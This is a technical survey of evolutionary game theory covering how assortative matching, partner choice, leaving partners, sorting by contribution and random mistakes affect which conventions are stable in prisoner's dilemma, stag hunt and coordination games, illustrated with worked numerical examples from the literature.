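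| Candidates (k) | Prisoner's dilemma: tipping point | Prisoner's dilemma: stable mix | Stag hunt: tipping point | Hawk-dove: share of hawks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

So all-defect is formally stable at both k = 1 and k = 10. At k = 1 it withstands any number of cooperators, but at k = 10 five cooperators in a population of a hundred are enough to overturn it. Partner search reduces the size of the disturbance that all-defect can survive without changing whether it is stable.

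With more than two strategies, Izquierdo and colleagues prove that from almost any start, a large enough k takes the population to, or close to, the state in which everyone uses the strategy that does best against itself. In one of their examples, a coordination game, two players each earn 1, 2 or 3 if both choose strategy 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and nothing if they choose differently. At the start, 60 per cent of players use strategy 1, 25 per cent strategy 2 and 15 per cent strategy 3. Under random matching the average payoffs to the three strategies are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, and everyone ends up on strategy 1. With k = 10 they are 1.00, 1.89 and 2.41, and everyone ends up on strategy 3. All three pure states are stable in both cases.

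A similar pattern appears in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026), a model in which rare types struggle to find mates of their own kind but also suffer less crowding from their own kind. The type's growth rate has an added term (1 − u)u/(u + a), where u is its share and a measures how hard mates are to find. The term is zero when u is 0 or 1, so the pure states are exactly as stable as in the ordinary game. In between, the relief from crowding outweighs the shortage of mates and the rarer type gains. If a = 0.01 and a type's payoff is always 0.5 lower than its rival's, the rival's pure state is stable only against shares of that type below about 1.1 per cent. Above that, the type with the lower payoff grows until it makes up 24 per cent of the population.

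### When cooperators pair off first

In partner search, players earn only from the encounters they start, and any number of players can pick the same candidate, so a rare defector among cooperators can always find a cooperator. If everyone instead has exactly one partner, cooperators who pair up with each other are no longer available to defectors.

Skyrms modelled this in 1994 with a detection filter. Players first pair up at random, and two cooperators who draw each other recognise one another and play. The remaining players pair up at random again and play whoever they draw. In a population of 980 cooperators and 20 defectors, about 20 cooperators draw a defector in the first round. The second round then has about 20 cooperators and 20 defectors, so each defector meets another defector about half the time, although defectors make up only 2 per cent of the population.

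For a general share x of cooperators, a fraction x of them pair off in the first draw. The pool contains x(1 − x) cooperators and 1 − x defectors, as fractions of the whole population, so cooperators make up x/(1 + x) of it. This gives

p(C | C) = x + (1 − x) · x/(1 + x) = 2x/(1 + x), and p(C | D) = x/(1 + x).

In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 0.9 each, two defectors earn 0.6 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1 and leaves the cooperator with 0. When a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability 2x/(1 + x) and so earns 1.8x/(1 + x) on average. A defector meets a cooperator with probability x/(1 + x) and another defector with probability 1/(1 + x), and so earns (x + 0.6)/(1 + x) on average. The two averages are equal when 1.8x = x + 0.6, at x = 0.75. Above that share cooperators earn more and the population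 moves to full cooperation, and below it the population moves to full defection.

With these payoffs, full cooperation is stable if rare defectors meet each other more than a quarter of the time, and the filter makes them do so half the time. Rare cooperators would need to meet each other more than two thirds of the time to overturn full defection, but that chance goes to zero because a rare cooperator seldom draws another in either round. Sobkowicz's cooperators also produced full cooperation by leaving defectors to meet each other. They refused apparent defectors even when they themselves carried the wrong label.

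In the running prisoner's dilemma example, the same filter gives a tipping point of 1/2. If cooperators get n rounds to find each other before the final draw, the tipping point works out to 1/(2n), so it falls to 1/4 with two rounds and 1/10 with five. Full defection remains stable for every finite n.

| Who meets whom | Rare cooperators meet cooperators | Rare defectors meet defectors | Stable pure states in the running prisoner's dilemma |
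|---|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 0 | 0 | all-defect |
| Two-pool process | α | α | all-defect if α < 1/3, all-cooperate if α > 1/3 |
| Search among k candidates | 0 | 0 | all-defect |
| Detection filter, one round | 0 | 1/2 | all-defect and all-cooperate |

Real partnerships probably lie between the filter and the search model. Marriage makes a person almost completely unavailable to other partners, whereas many people can ask the same person for advice. The difference matters most to rare defectors, who profit when cooperators can serve many partners.

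### Savage, Jeffrey and adaptive ratifiability

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gives the best-known alternative to Jeffrey's way of calculating expected payoffs. In Savage's calculation, the probabilities do not depend on the act. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, matches Savage's calculation to random pairing and Jeffrey's to correlated pairing.

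Savage's and Jeffrey's calculations can rank the strategies in opposite orders. With the detection filter, 80 per cent cooperators and Skyrms's payoffs, Savage's calculation uses the population shares and gives 0.72 for cooperating and 0.92 for defecting. Jeffrey's uses the chances that each kind of player faces. A cooperator meets a cooperator 89 per cent of the time and earns 0.80 on average, while a defector meets one 44 per cent of the time and earns 0.78. Cooperators therefore spread, as Jeffrey's calculation implies.

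Jeffrey's approach is controversial as a guide to individual choice. Someone who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of themselves may take their own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Critics object that the choice does not cause the copy to do anything, so this evidence gives no reason to cooperate. The objection has little force in a population model, where nobody has to choose. The probability that a cooperator meets another cooperator is a frequency there, and it affects cooperators' average payoff whatever brought the pairs together.

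Skyrms also used the comparison to explain inclusive fitness, Hamilton's way of counting effects on relatives. Inclusive fitness adds a correction to the payoff expected under random matching, and this correction must equal Jeffrey's figure minus Savage's. For a strategy that earns a against itself and b against the other strategy, the correction is r(a − b), where r is the strategy's probability of meeting itself minus its share of the population. In the two-pool process, r is α(1 − x) for cooperators and αx for defectors. With α = 1/2 and 1 per cent cooperators, r is 0.495 for cooperators and 0.005 for defectors, so the rare strategy gets nearly all the correction.

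Hamilton's 1971 shortcut does not account for this. It adds to each payoff the partner's payoff times their relatedness. Skyrms applied it to clones, whose relatedness is 1, in a game where two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and in a mixed pair the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 1. The adjusted payoffs are 6 for each of two cooperators, 4 for each of two defectors and 8 for each member of a mixed pair, so a mixture of cooperators and defectors appears stable. But clones who meet only each other never form mixed pairs, so cooperators always earn 3, defectors earn 2, and cooperation takes over. In a population of almost all cooperators, the correct calculation keeps the cooperators' payoff at 3 and adds 1 × (2 − 7) to the rare defectors' payoff, which lowers it from 7 to 2.

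The standard definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy has a related problem. It ignores encounters between newcomers unless newcomers and incumbents do equally well against incumbents. In 1994, Skyrms proposed replacing it with adaptive ratifiability. The term comes from ratifiability, an equilibrium condition that Jeffrey added in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* and that Skyrms (1990) examined as a condition on individual choice in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. While someone deliberates, their view of what a partner will do may change with what they expect to do themselves. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected payoff under the probabilities the person would hold after deciding on it.

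Adaptive ratifiability replaces the final decision in ratifiability with near-universal use of a strategy. A strategy is adaptively ratifiable if it earns more than every other strategy in all populations close enough to the one where everybody uses it, with each strategy's earnings calculated from the partners its users actually meet. The replicator dynamics returns the population to that state after any small disturbance, because the strategy's users earn more than the average in these nearby populations.

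Under random matching, and against one kind of newcomer at a time, adaptive ratifiability is the same as the ordinary definition of evolutionary stability. Under assortment, a strategy can meet either definition without meeting the other. In the running prisoner's dilemma with α = 1/2, defection meets the standard definition but is not adaptively ratifiable, since rare cooperators earn 1.5 and defectors earn 1. Cooperation fails the standard definition because a defector earns 4 from a cooperator, but it is adaptively ratifiable because rare defectors earn 2.5 on average. With the detection filter, both strategies are adaptively ratifiable.

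### Meeting the other kind

Negative assortment can arise when different kinds of player benefit from meeting each other, as in bargaining, where a large demand is compatible only with a small one. It can hardly change the two tests, because the chance that rare newcomers meet each other is already zero under random matching and cannot go lower. Negative assortment therefore cannot stabilise a pure state by keeping newcomers apart, though it can affect how far that state's basin extends.

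Negative assortment is also hard to model. Jensen and Rigos proved for two strategies that the index of assortativity cannot be a negative constant if everyone has one partner. When nobody in a population uses a given strategy, the incumbents' chance of meeting it is zero. The index is the strategy's chance of meeting itself minus the incumbents' chance of meeting it, so it cannot be negative in that population. Izquierdo and colleagues extended the argument to any number of strategies and then examined other ways of reversing the two-pool process.

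Under one mixing rule, each player meets a player of a different kind with probability α and a random player otherwise. In a population of 999 incumbents and one newcomer with α = 0.2, about 200 incumbents would each have to meet that one newcomer. The rule has a further problem when there are several strategies, because the incumbents' payoff as newcomers disappear depends on which newcomers disappear last.

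Another method, which works with two strategies, is to match a fraction α of the population so as to make as many mixed pairs as possible, and the rest at random. In the stag hunt, if stag hunters are the majority, every hare hunter in the matched fraction is paired with a stag hunter, and the remaining stag hunters in that fraction pair with each other. The tipping point rises from 0.75 to 0.78 at α = 1/2 and to 0.80 at α = 1. Even at α = 1, the basin of all-stag shrinks by only a fifth, because each hare hunter can spoil at most one hunt.

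With three strategies, this process makes a rare newcomer's payoff jump after a tiny change in the population's mix. Suppose that exactly half the population uses strategy 3, a few newcomers use strategy 1 and the rest use strategy 2. To form the most mixed pairs, everyone who doesn't use strategy 3 must pair with someone who does, so the newcomers meet only strategy 3. If strategy 2 has exactly half instead, they meet only strategy 2.

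Izquierdo and colleagues avoid these jumps by reversing partner search. A player looks at k candidates and picks one of a different kind if there is one. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability xᵏ, and a defector meets another defector with probability (1 − x)ᵏ. Stag hunters earn 4xᵏ, so the tipping point of the stag hunt rises to 0.87 at k = 2 and 0.97 at k = 10. All-stag is still stable, but at k = 10 a population reaches it only if more than 97 per cent are stag hunters at the start. The effect is much stronger than with mixed pairs because many stag hunters can pick the same hare hunter.

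In the prisoner's dilemma, reversed search widens the defectors' advantage from 1 to 2.5 when half the population cooperates and k = 2. In hawk-dove, hawks and doves look for each other. At k = 2 the population settles at 81 per cent hawks and everyone earns 0.04, compared with 50 per cent hawks and earnings of 0.5 under random matching.

Reversed search can stop a strategy from taking over, even one that earns more whatever the partner does. Suppose two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn nothing, and in a mixed pair the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 3. Cooperating always earns 1 more than defecting against the same partner, and under random matching everyone ends up cooperating. With k = 2 and a share x of cooperators, cooperators earn 1 + 3x² and defectors earn 3 − 3(1 − x)². All-cooperate remains stable, but a population that starts below 79 per cent cooperators settles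 at 21 per cent and earns 1.13 instead of 4. Defectors do as well as cooperators there because they find a cooperator 38 per cent of the time and earn 3, while cooperators find a defector 96 per cent of the time and earn only 1.

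## Leaving partners and sorting players by past conduct

Partner search and the detection filter both assume that players can tell cooperators from defectors before playing. Players who cannot tell them apart can still play a round and then decide whether to leave. If cooperators stay with cooperators and leave defectors, cooperative pairs last while other pairs break up, so defectors are overrepresented among the players looking for a partner. Cooperators then play each other more often than they would under random mixing, even though new pairs form at random. Economists call this conditional dissociation.

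### The pool of unattached players

In this version of the running prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, players without a partner enter a pool, where pairs form at random. If both members of a pair want to stay, the pair survives each round with probability 0.8, because chance events such as a move or a death can still separate them. Two cooperators therefore stay together for 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average. Every other pair lasts one round, since cooperators leave defectors and defectors leave each other in the hope of finding a cooperator.

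Let y be the cooperators' share of the pool. For each player in the pool, the population contains 5y² cooperators playing with cooperators, because those pairs accumulate over five rounds. It also contains y(1 − y) cooperators playing with defectors, the same number of defectors playing with cooperators, and (1 − y)² defectors playing with defectors. If half the population cooperates, the two types are equally numerous:

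5y² + y(1 − y) = y(1 − y) + (1 − y)²

This gives √5 · y = 1 − y, so cooperators make up y = 0.31 of the pool, although they are half the population. Defectors take a new partner from the pool every round, so they meet cooperators 31 per cent of the time. Cooperators meet cooperators 5y/(5y + 1 − y) of the time, which is 69 per cent. The index of assortativity α is the difference between these two rates, 0.38, which is above the 1/3 that cooperators need to earn more than defectors in this game.

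The calculation uses a formula from *Repeated Games with Endogenous Separation* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and van Veelen, 2021), in which a strategy's share of the population is proportional to its share of the pool times the average length of its partnerships. The calculation assumes that pairings settle into a steady pattern before many players change strategy.

| Cooperators in the population | Cooperators in the pool | Cooperators' chance of meeting a cooperator | α | Cooperators' lead in payoff |
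|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 0.04 | −0.89 |
| 10% | 8% | 30% | 0.22 | −0.34 |
| 25% | 17% | 50% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50% | 31% | 69% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 50% | 83% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90% | 70% | 92% | 0.22 | −0.34 |
| 99% | 95% | 99% | 0.04 | −0.89 |

α peaks when half the population cooperates and falls to zero as either type becomes rare. Rare cooperators seldom meet a partner worth keeping. Rare defectors do pile up in the pool, where they are nearly five times as common as in the population, but when 1 per cent of the population defects, 95 per cent of the pool still consists of cooperators to exploit. So all-defect is stable and all-cooperate is not, exactly as under random matching. What leaving adds is a tipping point at 25 per cent cooperators and a stable mix at 75 per cent, in which everyone earns 2.5. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to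 stable coexistence with cooperation*, also report such a mix, in theory and in an experiment.

The stable mix exists only if cooperative pairs last long enough. The peak value of α is (s − 1)/(s + 1), where s is the square root of the average number of rounds a cooperative pair lasts, so it exceeds 1/3 only if that average is above four. With a survival probability of 0.9, the tipping point falls to 9 per cent cooperators and the stable mix rises to 91 per cent. At 0.95, these figures are 4 and 96 per cent.

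The source of replacement partners also matters. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), a player whose partnership ends draws a new partner from the whole population instead of the pool. With half the population cooperating and survival at 0.8, cooperators would then meet cooperators 83 per cent of the time and defectors would meet them 50 per cent of the time, so α would be only 1/3. The stable mix would have 50 per cent cooperators instead of 75. A pool does more for cooperation because defectors cannot be matched with cooperators who are already paired with each other, as with the detection filter.

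Defectors could help cooperators further by staying with each other. If all like-with-like pairs last five rounds and mixed pairs last one, α is 2/3 when half the population cooperates, and the tipping point drops from 25 to 3 per cent. Křivan and Cressman (2020), in *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, argue that the best rule for cooperation in larger groups also keeps together only uniform groups, those made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. But a defector who stays with another defector earns 1 for certain, while one who leaves has some chance of earning 4, so selection favours defectors who leave. Uniform groups also rarely form. When half the pool cooperates, half of new pairs are uniform, but only 1 in 512 new groups of ten are.

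### Earlier versions of the idea

Schuessler studied a strategy of this kind in 1989 under the name CONCO, and later authors called close variants Out-for-Tat and Walk Away. Most of these authors ran computer contests against a chosen set of rivals, such as versions of Tit-for-Tat, which makes it hard to separate the effect of leaving from the effect of retaliating. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo removed retaliation in *Leave and let leave*. Each player in their model has one of eight strategies, which set whether it always cooperates or always defects, whether it leaves after the partner cooperates, and whether it leaves after the partner defects.

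They used the same payoffs as the running example and varied how long players live. With lifetimes under about 8 rounds, cooperation nearly vanished whatever the starting mix of strategies. This agrees with the four-round condition above, since a pair lasts only while both partners survive, and pairs average four rounds when individuals average 7.5. With longer lifetimes, both a cooperative and an uncooperative outcome were possible, and the cooperative outcome's basin of attraction grew with lifetime until it covered every starting mix. That took a lifetime of 38 rounds when 5 per cent of new players picked a strategy at random, 182 rounds at 1 per cent, and more than 1,000 at 0.1 per cent. Random choice keeps adding a few cooperators to the population, and fewer are needed to pass the tipping point when partnerships last longer.

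In one run that began with naive cooperators who never left anyone, defectors who stayed to exploit them spread first. As the naive cooperators died out, the defectors ran short of victims, and cooperators who left defectors took over.

Economists had meanwhile studied the same situation as "voluntarily separable" games. In *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Games with Social Norms*, Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2010) let players contribute any amount. Some contribute the amount x that a norm demands and stay with anyone who does the same, while others contribute nothing and leave after every round. The free riders help sustain the norm because they make a contributing partner worth keeping, since anyone who cheats such a partner goes back to a pool where free riders are common.

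Suppose that contributing x raises the partner's payoff by x and lowers the contributor's by x²/2, and that pairs again survive with probability 0.8. Contributors and free riders have equal payoffs when αx = x²/2, so a norm can survive only if x is 2α. Since α is at most 0.38, the most demanding norm that can survive is a contribution of 0.76. Half the population follows it, and the average payoff is 0.24. A norm of 0.60 has 81 per cent compliance and an average payoff of 0.34. If everyone contributed, the best norm would be 1, with a payoff of 0.5, but free riders could then invade. Most norms have two mixes at which the types have equal payoffs, and only the one with more contributors is stable, as with the earlier mixes of 75 and 25 per cent.

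Leaving can also bring unlike players together. In an example from Izquierdo, Izquierdo and van Veelen, strategy 1 earns 3 from any partner, while strategies 2 and 3 earn 5 from each other and nothing from anyone else. Under random matching, everyone ends up on strategy 1. If players stay only with partners who give them their best payoff, and pairs survive with probability 0.9, a population split evenly between strategies 2 and 3 is stable and has a very large basin of attraction. Players in this population spend ten of every eleven rounds with a partner using the other strategy, so they earn 4.54 on average and the index of assortativity is −0.82.

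### When players can also retaliate

*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) allows players to respond to a defection by defecting back, leaving, or any combination of the two. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner b. With b = 3, this is the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Players learn nothing about a new partner's past behavior.

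When players can leave their partners, no equilibrium has everyone cooperating from the first round, because a newcomer could defect, leave, and do the same to the next partner, earning the highest possible payoff in every round. Cooperative strategies have to start with one or more rounds of mutual defection, known as a trust-building phase, which makes a new partner less valuable than an established one.

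Graser and colleagues compared two strategies that defect in the first round and then cooperate. If a partner defects after the first round, g₁ defects for good, while c₁ leaves. Their rival, always-defect, never leaves. Users of g₁ therefore never separate from anyone, so matching stays random. With b = 3 and a survival probability of 0.8, g₁ spreads against always-defect once its share passes 12.5 per cent. Users of c₁ leave always-defect players after two rounds, and those players return to a pool where they mostly meet each other. By the model's payoffs, the tipping point for c₁ is 5 per cent, so in this pairing leaving more than halves the basin of always-defect.

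When defectors are rare, however, leaving punishes them less than staying and defecting does. A lone always-defect player among users of g₁ exploits a partner once, is then stuck with that partner's defection, and earns an average of 0.48 per round. Among users of c₁, the same player keeps finding new partners to exploit and earns 1.33. The incumbents earn 1.6, so the defector does worse than they do in both cases, but by much less among users of c₁.

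A player who defects in the first round and then always cooperates, whatever the partner does, earns as much as the incumbents while nobody else defects. Such players can therefore become common by chance, which lets always-defect invade. Graser and colleagues found that always-defect has a smaller basin of attraction in three-way mixtures with c₁ than in those with g₁. With c₁, as the population returns to cooperation, selection also removes more of the players who no longer punish. This advantage exists only if a second mutant arrives before the first has died out or taken over. If mutations are extremely rare, c₁ and g₁ are equally vulnerable.

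The option to leave also gives a population a new way out of full defection. In a population that always defects, players who defect and then leave do as well as the others and can become common by chance. Users of c₁ can then invade at no risk, because partners who leave after the first round never get to exploit them. Two users of c₁ who meet go on to cooperate, so here any chance of meeting each other, however small, is enough for them to spread.

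In simulations of 100 players with values of b up to 6 and survival probabilities up to 0.95, the option to leave raised average cooperation by 42 per cent and did not lower it for any combination of the two. Graser and colleagues point out that the exact figure depends on the range of values. The result is also limited to a model in which players never make mistakes, everyone has exactly one partner at a time, and anyone in the pool is equally likely to meet anyone else there. No equilibrium lasts forever, so the simulated populations move back and forth between cooperation and full defection, and the figures are averages over these swings.

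Trust-building helps cooperation even when nobody changes partners. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) models two players who each follow a fixed sequence of moves and start again together whenever their moves differ. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 5 and the cooperator 0. If players are patient, cooperation is stable only when it follows at least two opening rounds of defection. Cooperators who open with two such rounds gain on players who always defect once they make up more than a third of the two groups combined. With five rounds, they need to be only more than a ninth, because a longer opening lets the defectors exploit them less often. The population therefore tends to settle on openings that are longer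 than the best one and give lower payoffs.

Players with several partners can meet a defector less often without leaving altogether. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, models this with links that quickly become as strong as the two players' average level of cooperation, which is 1 for two full cooperators, 1/2 for a mixed pair and 0 for two defectors. If half the population cooperates, two thirds of a cooperator's meetings and all of a defector's meetings are with cooperators, so the index of assortativity is −1/3. If cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner b, cooperators still earn more in total when b is above 3, because they play three times as many games. In the paper's simulations, too, adjustable links made little difference below that value and led to much more cooperation above it. The index is therefore not enough to tell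 which strategy does better when some players have more meetings than others.

### Sorting by record

A group or an institution can also sort players by what they did earlier. In Salahshour (2021), *Evolution of cooperation and consistent personalities in public goods games*, players form random groups of ten and each decides whether to contribute 1 to a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r₁ and the group shares it equally. A second game follows with factor r₂, in which a player may choose differently. Under one rule Salahshour studied, only those who contributed in the first game play the second. Under the other, defectors also play a second game, but only with each other.

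In a population of defectors, a lone player who contributes in both games loses 1 − r₁/10 in the first. This player is alone in the second game, contributes 1 and gets back r₂. Contributing in both games therefore earns more than defecting if r₂ is above 2 − r₁/10, which is 1.82 when r₁ is 1.8. The threshold is the same under both rules. Rare cooperators can do well here without meeting each other only because the model lets one person play a public goods game alone and keep the whole return. If playing alone returned nothing, they would again depend on meeting each other.

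Above the threshold, success attracts free riders. When only first-round contributors play again, those who contribute in both games spread first. Players who contribute in the first game only to get into the second, and then pay nothing, come next. They make the second game worthless, so people stop contributing in the first, and the cycle starts again. Salahshour's examples at a mutation rate of one in a thousand show where this happens:

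| | Only contributors play again (r₁ = 1.8) | Defectors also play again, separately (r₁ = 2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, few contributors | r₂ = 2 | r₂ = 2 |
| Cycles, with cooperation only in the contributors' group | r₂ = 3.8 | r₂ = 2.4 |
| Cycles, with cooperation in both groups | does not occur | r₂ = 4.8 |
| Steady, with a mix of strategies | r₂ = 8.8 and 9.8 | r₂ = 5.6 |

The columns use different values of r₁, so the boundaries are not directly comparable. Under the first rule, cycles disappear if r₁ is large enough, and they occur over a wider range when mutations are rarer. Under the second rule, some combinations of r₁ and r₂ have two stable outcomes, either the two kinds of cycle or a steady state and the more cooperative cycle. In these regions the more cooperative cycle has a very small basin, so few random starts lead to it.

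Giving defectors a game of their own raised cooperation in the second round. When free riders overrun one group, the other becomes more attractive, and this competition between groups keeps contributors in the population. The defectors' game did not always help in the first round, where cooperation peaked at intermediate values of r₂, because players have less reason to pay to enter the contributors' group when the defectors' group also works well.

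Sorting players by record helps cooperators only if the record predicts what players will do next. Salahshour measured this as how much more likely first-round contributors were than first-round defectors to contribute in the second game. The difference started at zero, because the strategies were initially independent, and was never negative afterwards. Contributors' groups tend to be smaller because entry is costly, so each member gets back more of what they contribute, and selection links contributing in the first round to contributing in the second.

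### Ranking players by contribution

The economist Anna Gunnthorsdottir and co-authors analysed a stricter way to sort players and tested it in the laboratory. Everyone chooses a contribution, then an organiser ranks all the players by contribution and fills the groups from the top, breaking ties at random. Suppose twelve players are sorted into groups of four. Each has 1 unit to keep or contribute, and the organiser doubles each group's contributions and shares them equally among its members, so a contributed unit returns 0.5 to everyone in the group, including the contributor.

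If nobody contributes, everyone earns 1. A single player who contributes ranks first but can only be grouped with non-contributors, and earns 0.5. So universal free riding is an equilibrium.

If everyone contributed, each player would earn 2, but this is not an equilibrium because a lone free rider would be ranked last, be grouped with three contributors, and earn 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Ten full contributors and two free riders do form an equilibrium. The ranking puts them into two groups of four contributors and one group with two of each kind. Contributors earn 2 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise, or 1.8 on average, and free riders earn 2. A contributor who stopped contributing would be placed in the last group with one contributor and earn 1.5, and a free rider who started contributing would earn 1.86 on average, so nobody gains by changing. The twelve players earn 22 in total, compared with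 12 if nobody contributes and 24 if everyone does.

The good equilibrium depends on the random tie-break, because each contributor accepts some risk of being grouped with the free riders for a good chance of avoiding them. Players who simply copy whoever earns more would also not stay at this equilibrium, since the two free riders earn more than the average contributor. If one contributor copies them, the three free riders earn 1.5 each and the nine contributors average 1.83, so free riders then start copying contributors.

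In a large population, a few contributors can upset the equilibrium in which everyone free rides. If three of a thousand players contribute, the ranking puts them in the same group and they earn 1.5 each, while free riders average barely more than 1. Three are enough however large the population is, because the ranking still groups them together.

Rankings are rarely this accurate, and Heinrich Nax and co-authors extended the theory to noisy rankings, which fall between perfect ranking and random grouping. In a simple version with a large population, the organiser sorts a fraction β of players correctly and groups the rest at random. A player who contributes loses 0.5 after receiving their own share of the return. Correct sorting gives contributors three contributing partners and free riders none, a difference worth 1.5 to each player. Contributing is therefore the better choice if 1.5β is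 more than 0.5, which means the organiser has to sort more than a third of the players correctly.

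## Random mistakes and long-run selection between conventions

If players always move towards the strategy that earns more, a population's starting mix decides which of two stable states it reaches. If they sometimes make mistakes, chance will eventually carry the population across the tipping point and, later, back again. Over a long enough time the starting mix stops mattering, so researchers compare the states by how much time the population spends in each. Economists call a stable state a convention when everyone in it uses the same strategy and nobody gains by deviating alone.

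### Counting mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population of fixed size. In every period each player plays everyone else, so payoffs depend only on the mix of strategies. The strategy with the higher average payoff then gains users. Finally, each player switches strategy by mistake with a small probability ε.

In a stag hunt with 100 players, z of whom hunt stag, z − 1 of a stag hunter's 99 possible partners also hunt stag. Stag hunters therefore earn 4(z − 1)/99 on average, while hare hunters earn 3, so stag hunters do better once z reaches 76. It takes 76 mistakes at about the same time to move the population from all-hare to all-stag, but only 25 to move it back.

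Suppose everyone adopts the better strategy in each period before the mistakes happen. With a mistake rate ε of one in ten, 25 or more of 100 stag hunters err together about once in 76,500 periods, while 76 or more of 100 hare hunters err together about once in 10⁵⁴ periods. The population is therefore close to all-hare nearly all the time. The chance of k mistakes at once is roughly proportional to εᵏ, so lowering ε makes both events rarer but increases the share of time spent at all-hare. That share goes to 1 as ε goes to zero. A state that keeps a positive share of the time in this limit is called stochastically stable.

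The same argument applies to any coordination game with two strategies. The convention with the larger basin of attraction takes more mistakes to overturn, and under random matching this is the risk-dominant convention.

Evolutionary stability concerns how a very large population responds to a single small disturbance. In this test, the population is finite, the disturbances never stop, and the mistake rate ε goes to zero only after calculating the long-run share of time spent in each state. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) applies both tests to populations of agents, where a state can repel every small invasion and still be displaced by a rare sequence of mistakes.

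*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) obtains selection with players who know much less. Each player samples what others did in the past, plays the best reply to that sample, and occasionally errs. Suppose players sample ten past choices, and hunting stag is the best reply if at least eight of the ten were stag hunts. In a population that has always hunted hare, eight mistaken stag hunts can start a shift to stag if the next players happen to sample all eight, because those players then hunt stag too and add to the record. In a population that has always hunted stag, three mistaken hare hunts can start a shift to hare in the same way. These numbers depend on the size of the sample, not the size of the population.

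Young's paper also gives a method for any number of conventions. Each convention can be reached from all the others by a set of routes, with one route leaving each of the other conventions and leading to it either directly or through other conventions. A convention's score is the smallest total number of mistakes that any such set requires. The stochastically stable convention is the one with the lowest score.

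In the earlier game, two players earn 1, 2 or 3 by both choosing strategy 1, 2 or 3. Convention i gives way to convention j when the share using j exceeds i/(i + j). With 100 players, it takes about 25 mistakes to go from convention 1 to convention 3 and about 40 to go from 2 to 3, so the total for convention 3 is 65. The smallest totals for conventions 2 and 1 are 85 and 115. Strategy 3 has the smallest total of the three, so it is selected in the long run, even though without mistakes a population with 60 per cent on strategy 1 settled on that strategy. Economists count mistakes in the same way to study unequal conventions between social classes.

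### Assortment reverses the selection

In the two-pool process with α = 0.6, stag hunters earn 2.4 + 1.6(z − 1)/99, where z is the number of stag hunters. This exceeds the hare hunters' payoff of 3 once z reaches 39. It now takes 39 mistakes to leave the all-hare convention and 62 to leave all-stag, so all-stag is stochastically stable.

The general condition is that the tipping point lies below one half, which means that cooperators earn more than defectors when half the population cooperates. Write R, S, T and P, the usual letters for cooperation games, for the payoffs called a, b, c and d so far. When half the population cooperates, a player meets the same strategy with probability α + (1 − α)/2 = (1 + α)/2 and the other strategy with probability (1 − α)/2. Multiplying both sides by two gives the condition for the cooperative convention to win:

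(1 + α)R + (1 − α)S > (1 − α)T + (1 + α)P

When mistakes are rare, long-run selection favors the convention that earns R against itself if (1 + α)R + (1 − α)S > (1 − α)T + (1 + α)P, where α is the degree of assortment. At α = 0 this is R + S > T + P, the usual test for risk dominance. In the stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0 and T = P = 3, the condition becomes 4(1 + α) > 6, so selection switches from hare to stag as α rises past 1/2.

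The condition applies only where both conventions are stable. In the prisoner's dilemma where a defector earns 3.5 against a cooperator, both are stable when α is between 0.2 and 1/3, and the condition is met when α is above 3/11, or about 0.27. In the long run, the population therefore spends most of its time defecting at α = 0.25 and cooperating at α = 0.3.

Assortment can also change which stable state is selected in the long run without changing which states are stable. When stag hunters search among three candidates, all-hare remains stable, but leaving it takes 38 mistakes, while leaving all-stag takes 63. In the prisoner's dilemma with two candidates, about 21 mistakes move the population from all-defect to the mix with 79 per cent cooperators, and about 58 move it back. The mixed state is therefore selected in the long run, although all-defect is also stable.

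Wu (2016), in *Evolving assortativity and social conventions*, let players choose the matching pattern by majority vote. In coordination games they vote either for complete segregation or for as much integration as possible. The convention that is better for everyone is then always stochastically stable, though the risk-dominant one sometimes is too. Cui (2018), in *Matching, Imitation, and Coordination in Networks*, let players imitate their neighbours and leave their partners, and found conditions under which a large society ends up playing the efficient action.

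### Average opponents and actual pairs

"Random matching" has two meanings. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, each strategy earns exactly its expected payoff against the population. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (1996), players form random pairs, play once and move to the strategy that actually earned more on average in the last round. As the mistake rate goes to zero, their population ends up at the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead of the risk-dominant one.

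Suppose that two of 100 hare hunters hunt stag by mistake. With probability 1/99 they meet each other and earn 4 each, while everyone else earns 3, and the whole population then adopts stag hunting. Moving the population back to hare hunting takes many more mistakes, because each hare hunter can spoil only one stag hunter's hunt. Even if every hare hunter meets a stag hunter, it takes 21 of them to bring the stag hunters' average below 3. In that case, 58 of the 79 stag hunters earn 4 and the other 21 earn nothing, for an average of 2.94.

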